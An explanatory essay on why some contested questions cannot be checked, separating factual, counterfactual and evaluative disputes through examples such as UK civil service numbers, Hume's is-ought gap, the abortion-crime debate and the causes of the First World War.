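# Factual Disputes and Evaluative Opinions: Why Some Contested Questions Have No Checkable Answer

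## What makes a question checkable

A factual dispute is a disagreement about how things are, were or would be. An evaluative dispute is a disagreement about what is good, right, better or too much. Some factual disputes go on for generations because the evidence that would end them is gone, and philosophers have argued for centuries over whether a claim about value can be true. It is therefore unsafe to assume, as many people do, that evidence can end any factual dispute or that a dispute about values is "just opinion" and has no right answer. Outside philosophy, schools, courts, newspapers and pollsters also draw a line between fact and opinion, but not all in the same place.

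The British civil service staffs the UK's central government departments and the Scottish and Welsh governments. How many people work in it? Why has the number gone up? Is it too high?

Official statistics will settle a dispute about the size of the UK civil service once people agree whom to count and how. The Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers* reports 523,185 full-time equivalent staff in June 2026, up 36% from 384,230 in June 2016. In full-time equivalents, someone who works three days a week counts as 0.6 of a person, according to the Institute's *Whitehall Monitor 2026*. Civil Service World's *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* gives both measures for March 2026, with 558,000 people employed and 524,000 full-time equivalents. Neither measure includes teachers, police officers, NHS staff or soldiers, so a question about everybody the state pays needs different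 statistics.

The cause of the rise is harder to check. The Institute for Government attributes it partly to preparations for leaving the European Union and to the pandemic. It attributes the largest increase, more than 63,350 staff in operational delivery, to pressure on frontline services. The accountants' body ICAEW, in *Chart of the week: a peak in the civil service*, points to work that came back from Brussels, such as customs, farm subsidies and the regulation of medicines, and for later years to rising numbers of immigrants and asylum seekers. Staffing records provide some evidence. The health department grew by 46% between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2021, as one would expect if the pandemic was driving recruitment. But to work out what share of the rise Brexit caused, we would need to know how many civil servants there would have been if the 2016 referendum had gone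 the other way, and no records exist for that case.

Conservative governments, the Starmer government and now the Burnham government have all promised to shrink the service. A minister and a union official could agree on every number above and every cause, and still disagree about whether 523,185 is "too high", because one cares more about lower taxes and the other about shorter queues.

A statement's truth value is whether it is true or false. A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false. "The civil service has 523,185 staff" is truth-apt, but "Cut the civil service!" is not, and neither is a cheer for it. In *Facts vs. Opinions*, the philosopher Galen Barry reserves the word "claim" for utterances that can be true or false, which excludes questions and commands. A claim is checkable if somebody could obtain an observation or a record that would count for or against it by standards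 both sides accept. Checkability therefore depends on the people arguing as well as on the world. If the minister and the union official didn't trust the same statistics office, they couldn't check the headcount either.

A factual claim is about how things are, were or would be. "The civil service employs 300,000 people" is a factual claim, even though the number is wrong. "The civil service is too big" is an evaluative claim. Whether the civil service is too big is a mixed question, because the answer depends on both a factual claim about what would happen to waiting times if a tenth of the staff left and an evaluative claim about how important shorter waits are compared with lower taxes.

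### An answer that nobody can learn

Did Julius Caesar have an even number of hairs on his head when he died? Suppose everyone agrees on what counts as a hair on the head, excluding eyebrows and stubble. Then Caesar had some whole number of hairs, and that number was either even or odd. One answer is therefore true, but no one will ever find out which, because nobody counted the hairs and they no longer exist.

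A statement can be uncheckable and still have a truth value. People often infer from "nobody can know" that there's no truth of the matter, but the same reasoning would imply that the number of hairs Caesar had was neither even nor odd. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar example. The number of coins in Schwarz's pocket is either even or not, so either "the number is even" or "the number is not even" is an unknown truth.

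Some unknown truths are harder to recover than others. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, mentions what Caesar ate for breakfast on the day he was assassinated. Nobody knows, but Rescher thinks the information could in theory still come to light. A letter from the household might turn up. The number of hairs is less likely to be recovered, since it's hard to think why anyone would have recorded it, but somebody with enough patience could have counted them. We don't know these answers because of what people happened to do and what time destroyed, not because of anything peculiar about the questions.

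There is also a general argument that some truths cannot be known. Let p be a truth that nobody knows. Then "p, and nobody knows that p" is also true. Nobody can know this longer statement, because knowing it would require knowing p, and its second half would then be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability*, philosophers who rediscovered the argument in the 1970s took it to refute verificationism, the view that every meaningful statement is verifiable. In *Unknowable Truths*, Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024) find this argument and its successors less than decisive. The case of Caesar's hairs doesn't depend on the argument, since it relies only on arithmetic and a missing record.

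### Four obstacles to a check

Evidence can be lost, but it can also be out of reach from the start. Rescher gives the example of a speed limit that saves lives. Certain people would be dead without it, but no one, including them, can tell who they are. Pogge (2007) points to parts of the universe that are moving away so fast that, if present physics is right, no human can ever reach them to examine whatever leaves no trace in the light they send out. Claims about what would have happened can be uncheckable for the same reason. Barry gives students the sentence that Michael Jordan would beat LeBron James one-on-one if they were the same age. The sentence contains no value judgement, but nobody can stage the game to check it.

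A question can also be uncheckable because nobody has fixed what its words mean. Two historians who knew exactly how many hairs Caesar had could still disagree about whether he was bald. Pogge says there is no minimum number of hairs a man must have to avoid being bald, because the concept is too vague. A question about the size of the civil service can easily be made precise by specifying "full-time equivalents" or "heads". One historian could likewise decide that baldness begins below 10,000 hairs, but the other would have no reason to accept that definition. Whether vague statements lack a truth value is disputed. Epistemicists, a group of philosophers of language, hold that "bald" has a sharp cutoff that people are unable to find. If they are right, the question of whether Caesar was bald has an answer that we can't find, just like the question of whether he had an even number of hairs.

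In other cases the evidence is available and the words are clear enough, but the answer depends on a standard of value. A McGraw Hill textbook page describes someone who takes sugar in coffee and whose friend urges them to go without it for a week. The drinker can reply that they've tried that many times and the coffee doesn't taste as good. Another week would show more about what this person likes, but not which coffee is better, if the friend means something more than personal taste. A shared standard removes this obstacle. If the minister and the union official agreed that the service is too big whenever departments could lose staff without anybody waiting longer, they could run a trial to find out whether it is.

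Value judgments are not always obvious in a sentence. Calling a person cheap or a parent neglectful both describes and evaluates them, and philosophers call such concepts thick. "The Iraq War improved the Middle East", another of Barry's classroom sentences, looks like a factual report, but "improved" means "made better", which is an evaluation. It is just as common to mistake a factual claim for an evaluative one. "John thinks that abortion is immoral" contains a moral word but only reports what John thinks, so one can check it by asking him.

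Finally, some claims can't be checked by any possible observation. Philosophers have long discussed the possibility that a person is a brain in a vat, fed by a machine with exactly the experiences of an ordinary life. Schwarz suggests "I am not a brain in a vat" as a true sentence that one could reasonably class as unknown. Looking around doesn't help, because a brain in a vat would seem to see the same things. Claims about God are less clear examples. The philosopher John Corvino, in The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Fact/Opinion Distinction*, treats God's creation of the earth as an objective matter, since it happened or it didn't, whatever anyone believes. But believers and sceptics disagree about whether anything in the world counts as evidence for it, so it is disputed whether the claim belongs in this group.

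None of these four obstacles alone shows that a claim has no truth value. There are serious arguments that vague claims and evaluative claims have none, but those arguments need more than the fact that nobody can check the claims.

### No "ought" from "is" alone

Consider a short argument:

1. The civil service has grown by 36% since 2016.
2. Therefore ministers ought to shrink it.

Most readers will have supplied the missing premise without noticing, something like "ministers ought to shrink any service that grows that fast". The conclusion follows once that premise is added. But the premise is itself an "ought" sentence, and payroll statistics can't establish it. Someone who thinks the service was far too small in 2016 can accept line 1 and reject the rest.

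In Book III, Part I of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume observed that writers on morality start with statements about what is or is not the case, about God or human affairs, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought" or "ought not". Hume argued that an "ought" sentence introduces a new kind of connection, so these writers should explain how they derived it from the earlier statements, but they don't.

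In *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), the philosopher Charles Pigden reads Hume as making only a logical point, that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is" without a premise connecting them. Similarly, "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" is not valid by logic alone, because it needs a premise that gives the meaning of "bachelor". On this reading, Hume left open that "good" or "virtue" might also be definable in terms of ordinary facts, and he in fact offered such a definition, based on what an unbiased spectator would approve of.

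Taken literally, the slogan is false, as the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 with a joke example. "The English drink tea" entails "Either the English drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot", because "A or B" always follows from A. If the either-or sentence counts as a moral one, a moral conclusion follows from a plain fact. If it doesn't, then it and "The English do not drink tea" are both non-moral sentences, but together they entail the moral conclusion that every New Zealander ought to be shot.

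Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, repairs the principle, and Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Russell's later book of that name, explains the repair. In the standard logic of obligation, "it ought to be that A" is true when A holds in every ideal world. Now hold fixed how things actually are and switch only which worlds count as ideal. A descriptive sentence keeps its truth value through every such switch, while a normative one can go from true to false. The theorem runs:

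A descriptive set of premises entails a normative conclusion only if the conclusion stays true under every switch that begins from a situation in which all the premises are true.

To prove this, suppose the exception doesn't apply. Then there is a situation in which Γ is true and some switch makes φ false. Γ is descriptive, so it is still true after the switch. The premises are then true and the conclusion false, so Γ does not entail φ. Prior's first argument falls under the exception because, as long as the English drink tea, the either-or sentence stays true no matter which worlds are ideal. The premises of the second argument, taken together, are not descriptive, because whether they are all true depends on which worlds are ideal.

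A more useful example of the exception relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which many philosophers accept. If the principle is true, "ministers cannot halve the civil service overnight" entails that it is not the case that they ought to. People who accept the principle can therefore reject some claims about what someone ought to do on factual grounds, with no further premise about what is good.

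Pigden argues that Hume's point doesn't show that evaluative claims are neither true nor false, and the argument seems right. Russell's general result yields similar barriers elsewhere. Statements about particular things don't entail substantive statements about all things, and statements about the past don't entail substantive statements about the future. People don't generally take those barriers to show that generalisations and predictions are neither true nor false. Hume's point explains why payroll figures alone won't settle a dispute that depends on values, but it doesn't determine whether one side is right.

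### The schoolroom definition

Many people first learn to distinguish fact from opinion in a primary school exercise. *Why Our Children Don't Think There Are Moral Facts* (2015), by the philosopher Justin McBrayer, quotes two signs from his son's second-grade classroom. The signs defined a fact as "Something that is true about a subject and can be tested or proven" and an opinion as "What someone thinks, feels, or believes."

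McBrayer first objects that the definition of a fact mixes truth with proof. There could be life elsewhere in the universe even though no one can prove it. The true answer about Caesar's hairs would not be a fact under this definition, because nobody can test it. Proof also varies from person to person, so E=mc² would be a fact for a physicist but not for McBrayer.

The definition of an opinion also involves belief, and a belief can be true or proven. Hutchins and Kelley (2023), in *Fact and Opinion*, point out that it is a fact that George W. Bush was President of the United States, and that anyone who asserts it is expressing a belief. They call the usual contrast between fact and opinion a category mistake, because facts are parts of the world and opinions are in people's minds. Weddle (1985), in *Fact from Opinion*, tests the difference by noting that it makes sense to ask "Whose opinion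 is it?", while "Whose fact is it?" only makes sense as a joke. The test works, but it doesn't help pupils compare one statement with another, as teachers want them to, because every statement is somebody's.

A factual statement can be false. Hutchins and Kelley give the example "The city of Weslaco is in Starr County." Someone who has never heard of Weslaco, a city in Texas, can tell that this is a factual statement without knowing whether it's true. Because it is false, it can't be a fact as the classroom signs define one, and calling it an opinion would group a mistake about a county with judgements about beauty and justice. Weddle, who found the same problem in teaching materials thirty years before McBrayer's visit, asks readers to imagine two players betting on dice that are still under the cup. Their claims are about equally well supported, and it would be odd if lifting the cup made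 one claim a fact and the other an opinion. Barry reports that students who have moved on to sorting claims as descriptive or evaluative still often label "The earth is flat" evaluative because it isn't "factual".

Subject matter also causes confusion, because pupils learn to expect opinions to be about values when many are not. A patient might seek a second opinion on whether they have chronic fatigue syndrome, for example, and as Hutchins and Kelley say, two doctors who give conflicting diagnoses can't both be right. Yet under two of the four teaching definitions they quote, opinions are neither true nor false.

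Some commenters on Daily Nous' *Public School Curriculum Denies Moral Facts* (2015) defend the classroom version. Jamie Dreier suggests that "fact" in a classroom just means something like a truth that can be publicly established, and that philosophers shouldn't be too upset when other people use words differently. David Wallace likens the scheme to a simplified logical positivism, which most philosophers have given up, though for fairly subtle reasons. Dreier is probably right about what teachers mean. But a truth that can be publicly established still has to be true, so the scheme still has no category for the Weslaco example.

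It is less clear what should replace the distinction between fact and opinion. Corvino thinks people who use it confuse three other distinctions, those between belief and reality, between subjective and objective matters, and between describing and evaluating. Corvino tries a tidier definition, on which a statement of fact has objective content and is well supported by the available evidence, and every other statement is an opinion. But that makes "The earth is flat" an opinion because the evidence is against it, which is an odd way to classify a false factual claim. Corvino would rather drop the distinction and ask people for their reasons.

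Barry would drop it too, and teaches students to separate merely descriptive claims from evaluative ones. The advantage of this sorting is that it depends only on whether a claim makes a value judgement. It doesn't matter whether the claim is true or whether people argue about it. For example, scientists disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared, but the rival explanations are all descriptive. The sorting also leaves open whether there are moral truths. Some cases remain hard, such as whether "healthy" describes or evaluates.

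Hutchins and Kelley want to keep the old words, partly because journalism and the law of libel rely on them. No single test separates fact from opinion, they argue, and several criteria together do the work:

- Clear and well-established evidence can support a factual statement, while an opinion needs more complex argument and more interpretation.
- Evidence can establish decisively whether a factual statement is true or false, and it is less decisive for an opinion.
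- People agree much more about the facts than about matters of opinion.

They compare "fact" and "opinion" to words like "mud" and "weed", which people use easily but can hardly define. Such categories have typical members and borderline ones. "The United States is in North America" is a typical factual statement, while "European countries get better health outcomes from their health spending than the US does" is a borderline one. Statements can also move from one category to the other as evidence builds up, as the claim that the earth goes round the sun did. The comparison fits what they saw in their own teaching, where a student sorted statements by rules from elementary school, such as that any statement with a number in it is factual, and got most of them wrong. When the same student gave first reactions to a new set, the answers were mostly right.

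This account of how people use the two words is persuasive, and it comes close to treating checkability as a matter of degree. It is less helpful in explaining why a claim is hard to check. "There were 523,185 civil servants in June 2026" meets every criterion, and "There are too many civil servants" counts as an opinion. But "Caesar had an even number of hairs" fails the second criterion just as badly, though it contains no value judgement. Conversely, nearly everybody agrees that it is wrong to torture children, yet Barry's students still want to call that an opinion.

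## Known events with disputed causes: the fall in US crime and the war of 1914

Between 1991 and 2001, the US homicide rate fell by 43%, violent crime as a whole by 34% and property crime by 29%, according to the economist Steven Levitt's *Understanding Why Crime Fell in the 1990s* (2004). Those are police figures, and surveys that ask people about crimes against them show an even bigger drop. The fall is much easier to check than its causes. The Marshall Project's *10 not entirely crazy theories explaining the great crime decline* (2014) reports that researchers could not agree on why it happened. Tcherni-Buzzeo, in *The 'great American crime decline'*, counts 24 proposed explanations and finds that few are convincing when tested.

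Levitt credited four causes with most of the fall. He estimated that the growth of the prison population cut homicide and other violent crime by about 12% and property crime by about 8%, roughly a third of the whole decline. Legal abortion cut every category by about another 10%, and extra police by 5 or 6%. The end of the epidemic of crack, a form of cocaine whose street markets had brought many shootings, cut homicide by about 6% and had little effect on other crime. Levitt gave almost no credit to the strong economy, new policing methods, gun laws or the death penalty, whose effect on murder has long been disputed. His list did not include lead pollution, now a commonly proposed cause. The Brennan Center's *What Caused the Crime Decline?*, which also considers drinking and consumer confidence, attributes much less of the fall to prison than Levitt did.

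### What a causal claim says

If Levitt is right about prison and homicide, then homicide would have fallen by about 31% instead of 43% if America had locked up no more people in 2001 than in 1991 and everything else had happened as it did. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. It is a factual claim, and accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a view on whether imprisoning more people was a good idea.

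The shares of different causes need not add up to 100%. A gas explosion needs both a leak and a spark, so each accounts for all of it. Two researchers who give prison and policing different shares of the fall in crime may therefore disagree less than they seem to.

Researchers can't observe an America that built no new prisons, but they can compare the fifty states, which didn't all adopt the same policies in the same years. If crime falls by 30% in a state that changed a policy and by 10% in a similar state that didn't, the second state gives a rough estimate of what would have happened in the first without the change. The remaining 20 percentage points are attributed to the policy. This works only if crime would otherwise have followed the same trend in both states. Researchers can test that assumption in part by looking at earlier years. If the trends were already diverging before the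 policy changed, the comparison is suspect. Brexit's share in the growth of the civil service is harder to estimate because there was only one referendum and one United Kingdom.

### Legal abortion and the fall in crime

Donohue and Levitt (2001), in *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime*, proposed that legalized abortion had reduced crime, the most controversial cause on Levitt's later list. The Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* in January 1973. The first children born after the ruling were about seventeen when crime began to fall in 1991, and were just entering the years in which people commit most crime.

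Legalising abortion could have reduced crime in two ways. Fewer births mean fewer teenagers later, and so less crime even if the average teenager behaves as before. Economists call this the cohort-size effect. The second, which they call the selection effect, is controversial. Women often end pregnancies when they are very young, poor or alone, or don't want the child, and children born in those circumstances are more likely to commit crimes. If so, the children born after legalisation should commit fewer crimes per head.

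Donohue and Levitt first made a rough estimate from other people's research. Legalising abortion had cut births by 5.4%, which alone implies 5.4% fewer homicides by people born afterwards. Adjusting for the race, age and marital status of the mothers who had fewer children raised the figure to 12.5%, and then adjusting for unwanted births raised it to 18.5%. In 1997 people born after legalisation committed about 60% of crimes, so the expected fall in all homicides by then was about 11%.

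They then compared the five states that had legalised abortion around 1970 (Alaska, California, Hawaii, New York and Washington) with the rest, which did so about three years later. Between 1982 and 1997 violent crime fell by roughly 13% in the five early states and rose by roughly 18% elsewhere. From 1976 to 1982, when nobody born after legalisation was older than twelve, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference. But the early states also had nearly twice the abortion rate of the others in 1976, so the comparison does not separate the effect of legalising three years earlier from the effect of a permanently higher abortion rate.

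To use data from all the states, Donohue and Levitt constructed an "effective abortion rate", which weights the abortion rate for each birth year by that age group's share of current arrests. If half of the people arrested this year were 17 and half were 30, with 300 abortions per 1,000 live births when the younger group was born and no legal abortions when the older group was born, the effective rate would be 150. The actual effective rate for violent crime rose from about 63 in 1991 to 180 in 1997. States where it rose more had bigger falls in crime, even after allowing for prisons, police and the local economy. Donohue and Levitt concluded that legal abortion could account for about half of the national fall in crime between 1991 and 1997.

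Homicide by teenagers rose sharply in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which seemed to count against Donohue and Levitt's theory because those teenagers were born after abortion was legalised. Donohue and Levitt attributed the rise to crack and easily available guns, which they said outweighed the effect of abortion for a while. That may be right, but it means the timing of national crime trends can't prove much either way.

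New York and Utah differ in a great many ways besides abortion. The most persuasive test in the 2001 paper was therefore meant to compare people of different ages in the same state and the same year. If the 15-year-olds in Illinois in 1995 came from a year with more abortions than the 16-year-olds did, fewer of them should be getting arrested, beyond the usual difference between those ages. In outline, the equation is:

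log(arrests) = β × abortion rate + state-by-age effects + age-by-year effects + state-by-year effects + error

β is the effect Donohue and Levitt wanted to estimate. The state-by-year effects matter most because they remove the influence of anything that affected every age group in a given state and year, such as a new police chief or a factory closing in Illinois in 1995. Foote and Goetz (2008), in *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime*, a comment with the same title as the original paper, found that Donohue and Levitt's code had left those effects out. The published β for violent crime was −0.028, meaning that 100 more abortions per 1,000 births were associated with about 2.8% fewer arrests. Restoring the missing effects cut both the violent and property crime estimates by more than half.

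Foote and Goetz also objected that the equation used the number of arrests without adjusting for the number of people in each age group. Suppose births rise one year for reasons unrelated to abortion. The ratio of abortions to births then falls, and some years later there are more teenagers and more arrests. In the equation, this would look like evidence that abortion prevents crime. When Foote and Goetz used arrests per person, β fell to essentially zero.

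Donohue and Levitt conceded the coding mistake "with great embarrassment" in a working-paper reply. In their published reply, *Measurement Error, Legalized Abortion, and the Decline in Crime* (2008), they said that correcting it made the effect smaller but left it statistically significant. They also argued that their abortion figures had been too crude, because the figures recorded where an abortion took place rather than where the woman lived, and because many teenagers no longer live in the state where they were born. Random errors of this kind pull an estimate towards zero. Foote and Goetz reran the per-head test with Donohue and Levitt's improved figures. The estimated effect on property crime stayed at about zero, while the effect on violent crime was −0.021. Whether the violent crime estimate was statistically significant depended on how one allowed for the tendency of arrests of different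 age groups in the same state to move together, and it was not significant with the allowance Foote and Goetz preferred.

By this stage, two teams with opposed views were working from the same data, which Donohue and Levitt had shared, and arguing over how to compute a standard error. It is hard to imagine the minister and the union official narrowing their disagreement over whether the civil service is too big to such a technical question.

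The 2001 paper also predicted that, other things being equal, legal abortion would go on cutting crime by 1% a year for two decades. Donohue and Levitt (2019), in *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime over the Last Two Decades*, tested this on figures for 1998 to 2014, none of which existed when they made the prediction. They mostly kept to their original methods so that they couldn't pick whichever analysis came out best. In comparisons between states, the link between abortion and crime was at least as strong in the new period as in the original one. The final version, Donohue and Levitt (2020), estimates that abortion cut crime by 17.5% between 1998 and 2014, almost exactly the rate they had predicted.

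The new figures are good evidence against the suspicion that the original result was a fluke of a few years' data, but weaker evidence against the suspicion that high-abortion states differ from the others in some way that also lowers crime. If they were changing faster in that respect before 1997, they probably continued to do so afterwards, which would produce the same error in the new figures. Donohue and Levitt checked two obvious possibilities, imprisonment and policing. Prison populations grew faster in the low-abortion states, and those states had also narrowed the gap in police numbers, so neither can explain why the high-abortion states did better.

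Comparing arrests within states avoids much of this problem, but the new results there are mixed. In an appendix, Donohue and Levitt report arrests per person with the state-by-year effects included, as Foote and Goetz had asked. Higher abortion rates go with fewer violent arrests in both periods, but not with fewer property arrests in either. For the later period, Donohue and Levitt suggest that legal abortion had by then reduced unwanted pregnancies in the next generation, so a falling abortion rate no longer meant more unwanted children. This could be true, but if a high rate and a falling rate can both go with fewer unwanted births, it is harder to say what pattern of arrests would count against the theory.

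The overall estimate also seems too big. Violent crime fell by 50% between 1991 and 2014, and the 2020 paper estimates that abortion reduced it by 47%. That leaves almost none of the fall for prisons, police, crack and lead to explain, unless something else was pushing crime up the whole time. In 2004, Levitt himself estimated that prisons had reduced crime by 12% over ten years.

The effect of abortion on crime is easier to isolate in Romania than in the United States. Romania's communist government banned abortion in 1966, and births roughly doubled within a year. The ban ended in December 1989, and from the middle of 1990 monthly births fell by about a third. *The Impact of Abortion on Crime and Crime-Related Behavior* (Hjalmarsson, Mitrut and Pop-Eleches, 2019) compared people born in the months just before and just after each change. Both groups went to equally crowded schools, but only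 one group's mothers had had access to abortion. The number of crimes rose and fell with the number of births, but the number of crimes per person didn't change, so the study found a cohort-size effect and no selection effect.

Educated women in the cities had used abortion most before Romania banned it in 1966, so the extra children born under the ban came disproportionately from better-off homes, which could have hidden the harm of being unwanted. After the ban ended in 1989, there was little such shift in who was having children, and the crime rate still didn't change. Being unwanted may do less damage in Romania than in America. But Donohue and Levitt cite a study of sixteen Western European countries that found less homicide and theft after legalisation.

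Many of Donohue and Levitt's colleagues remain unconvinced. "Their story doesn't add up," the economist Theodore Joyce told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Donohue and Levitt claimed in a 2024 article that if they were wrong there was "no viable explanation" for the fall in crime. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes the article in *Abortion crime controversy update* (2024) and asks why a social trend should have a single explanation. He thinks the evidence still consists of "observational comparisons of trends in different sorts of states". In a reply included in the same post, the criminologists Graham Farrell and Nick Tilley point out that crime fell in all the rich countries, and they attribute this to better security, such as car immobilisers and door deadlocks. They add that American burglary and theft began falling in 1980, when the oldest children born after *Roe* were six. This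 is a good argument against abortion as the main cause everywhere, but it doesn't show that abortion had no effect in America. Britain and Canada had also relaxed their abortion laws in the late 1960s.

### Lead, and the newer fall in homicide

Lead damages the developing brain, and children exposed to it may grow up more impulsive and aggressive. American refiners removed most of the lead from petrol between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, so the children who benefited reached the peak age for crime in the 1990s. Reduced lead exposure is therefore an alternative to legal abortion as an explanation for the fall in crime in those years. Unlike abortion law, lead exposure also varied with traffic and the age of housing, so researchers can compare areas that differed in these respects.

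*The lead-crime hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combined 542 estimates from 24 studies. A meta-analysis can reveal publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. Small, imprecise studies should miss the true value in both directions, so if nearly all the published ones err on the high side, studies with low estimates probably went unpublished. Higney and colleagues found this bias and corrected for it, trying over a million versions of the analysis. On their main estimate, a 10% cut in lead lowers crime by about 0.9%, and cleaner air and petrol may account for between 7% and 28% of the American fall in homicide. If the correction is sound, that range rules out both the view that lead explains most of the fall and the view that it explains none of it.

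Homicide has since risen and fallen again, much faster than before. According to the FBI, murders rose by nearly 30% in 2020, then fell by about 12% in 2023 and 15% in 2024. The Council on Criminal Justice, a research group, counted 21% fewer homicides in 2025 than in 2024 across 35 cities. Neither lead nor abortion can explain these changes, because both affect crime slowly, as one generation replaces another. Rohit Acharya and Rhett Morris, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2024, blamed the rise on the pandemic. Cities where more young men in poor neighbourhoods lost their jobs, and more teenage boys were shut out of school, in the spring of 2020 had larger increases in murder for the rest of that year. Murder fell as work and school came back. Others give more weight to changes in policing after the killing of George Floyd, or to the boom in gun sales. These explanations imply different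 timings in different cities, so they can be tested by comparing when murders rose and fell in each city.

The abortion hypothesis will also get another test. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*, and many states banned abortion. The first children born under the bans will be seventeen around 2040. The effect on births may be small and hard to find, because women in those states can travel or order pills, but researchers can say in advance which states to watch.

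### Why war came in 1914

The main events of the summer of 1914 are as well established as the fall in crime. On 28 June Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. A week later Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support whatever it decided to do about Serbia. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia mobilised its army, Germany declared war on Russia and France and invaded Belgium, and by the night of 4 August Britain was at war too.

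The July crisis happened only once, so historians can't compare it with a case in which Princip missed. Some historians have thought this makes "what if" questions pointless. Eduard Meyer, a German historian of the ancient world, called them unanswerable and therefore idle. The sociologist Max Weber replied in a 1906 essay that historians, Meyer included, ask them constantly. Meyer had written that the Greek victory over the Persians at Marathon mattered enormously for European culture, which can only mean that European culture would have developed very differently if the Persians had won.

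Weber said that to make such a judgement, a historian imagines one element of the situation absent or altered and leaves the rest alone. The historian then asks what one would have expected to follow, given what is known about how people and institutions generally behave. In the case of Marathon, there was evidence that Persia had often ruled conquered peoples through their priests. Weber therefore called a Greece under the priests, if Persia had won, an "objective possibility", meaning that it was based on evidence about the world and not just on the historian's imagination.

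The same method distinguishes important causes from those that were only the last to occur. In March 1848 two shots outside the royal palace in Berlin set off street fighting. If the city was so tense that almost any incident would have done the same, Weber would call the shots a chance cause and the tension an "adequate" cause, meaning one that made fighting likely across a wide range of possible incidents. Weber thought historians could often say that one condition favoured an outcome more than another did, but couldn't put numbers on the likelihoods.

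Historians disagree about whether Sarajevo was like the shots in Berlin. Those who think that alliances, arms races and war plans had made a great war very likely say that another event would have started it. Those who disagree can point to earlier crises that did not lead to one, which are the closest thing to a comparison group. In the winter of 1912–13, Austria-Hungary and Russia both had extra troops near their common border, and both stood down. Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in that crisis but urged it to act quickly in July 1914. Franz Ferdinand, who had repeatedly argued against a war with Serbia, was also dead by then. Comparing two crises is a much weaker method than comparing fifty states over thirty years, because the crises differed in many ways at once, but it still suggests that Germany's promise of support made a difference.

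The German historian Fritz Fischer saw that promise as central to the war's origins. *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961), published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, drew on government files that few people had studied. Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had wanted a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and had knowingly risked one with Russia and France. A key piece of his evidence was a memorandum of September 1914 in which Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg set out plans for annexations and for German economic control of central Europe. Critics led by Gerhard Ritter objected that the memorandum shows what the government wanted once the fighting had begun, not why it acted as it did in July. Fischer's *War of Illusions* (1969) went further and traced a deliberate plan back to a meeting in December 1912, at which the Kaiser and his military chiefs had discussed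 going to war. Most historians have found this claim too strong, partly because so little preparation seems to have followed the meeting.

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) attributes the war to decisions in several capitals, each made by people who underestimated what the others would do. Clark gives a lot of space to the Serbian officers who armed Princip's group, Russia's decision to mobilise, and French encouragement of Russia. He prefers to ask how the war came about rather than why, because asking why leads people to look for a culprit. Historians closer to Fischer, such as Annika Mombauer and John Röhl, reply that the governments in Vienna and Berlin chose a war with Serbia knowing that Russia might join, and that blunders elsewhere don't make the other governments equally responsible.

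Some of this dispute is about facts, such as what Bethmann Hollweg expected Russia to do, whether Austria-Hungary would have attacked without German backing, and whether Germany would have stayed out if Russia had delayed its mobilisation by a week. Nobody can test these questions directly, but letters, diaries and the minutes of meetings provide evidence on all of them.

### From cause to blame

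The archduke's driver took a wrong turning in Sarajevo and stopped the car a few feet from Princip. If he had taken the right road, Franz Ferdinand would probably have survived the day, and war might not have come that summer. Yet nobody blames the driver for the First World War. To blame someone, we need to know that things would have gone better without what they did, and we also need a view of what they should have done and what they could reasonably have foreseen.

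Two historians could give the same account of the causes, agreeing that Germany would not have declared war on 1 August if Russia hadn't mobilised, and still blame different governments. One might think Russia was entitled to protect a small country from a larger neighbour, while the other thinks no government was entitled to risk a European war for Serbia, whose own officers had helped the assassins. Likewise, Fischer's critics could have accepted everything he said about the risks Germany ran and still have thought such risks normal for a great power in 1914.

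The peace treaty of 1919 combined the questions of cause and blame. Under Article 231, Germany accepted responsibility for "causing" the Allies' losses in a war that German "aggression" had imposed on them. "Causing" can be purely factual, but "aggression" is a thick concept because it both describes an attack and condemns it. The article was meant to justify making Germany pay reparations. German governments of the 1920s responded by publishing documents and funding research to show that other countries had also helped cause the war, as though this would automatically make those countries share the blame.

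In ordinary speech, it is easy to slip from saying what caused an event to saying who was to blame for it. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) told people about a receptionist whose pens office assistants were allowed to take but professors were not. One morning a professor and an assistant each took a pen, and later the receptionist had none left to write down an important message. People mostly agreed that the professor had caused the problem and denied that the assistant had, although the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one. Similarly, someone who says that Germany, or Russia, "caused" the war may already have decided who broke the rules.

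Whether legal abortion reduced crime is a separate question from whether abortion is right. Donohue and Levitt wrote in 2001 that they meant only to show that a link between abortion and crime existed, not to call it "good" or "just". Opponents of abortion can accept every number in the paper, and supporters can reject them all, without changing their views on abortion. People have nonetheless treated the hypothesis as a political position. A former Minneapolis police chief who had called abortion an effective way of preventing crime was attacked for it when he ran for governor in 1994, and then fell sharply in the polls.

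Evidence has ruled out some answers to the question of what caused the war. Germany claimed in its declaration of war on France that French airmen had bombed railway lines near Karlsruhe and Nuremberg, and no historian now believes it. The French government's published collection of documents made it look as if Russia had mobilised its whole army in response to Austria-Hungary's general mobilisation. The archives show that the Russian order came first, on 30 July, and the Austrian one a day later. A historian defending Russia today has to accept that order of events, just as anyone defending the abortion hypothesis has to include the state-by-year effects. But historians cannot determine from documents whether Russia ought to have stood by Serbia.

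## Whether a very small dose of radiation does harm

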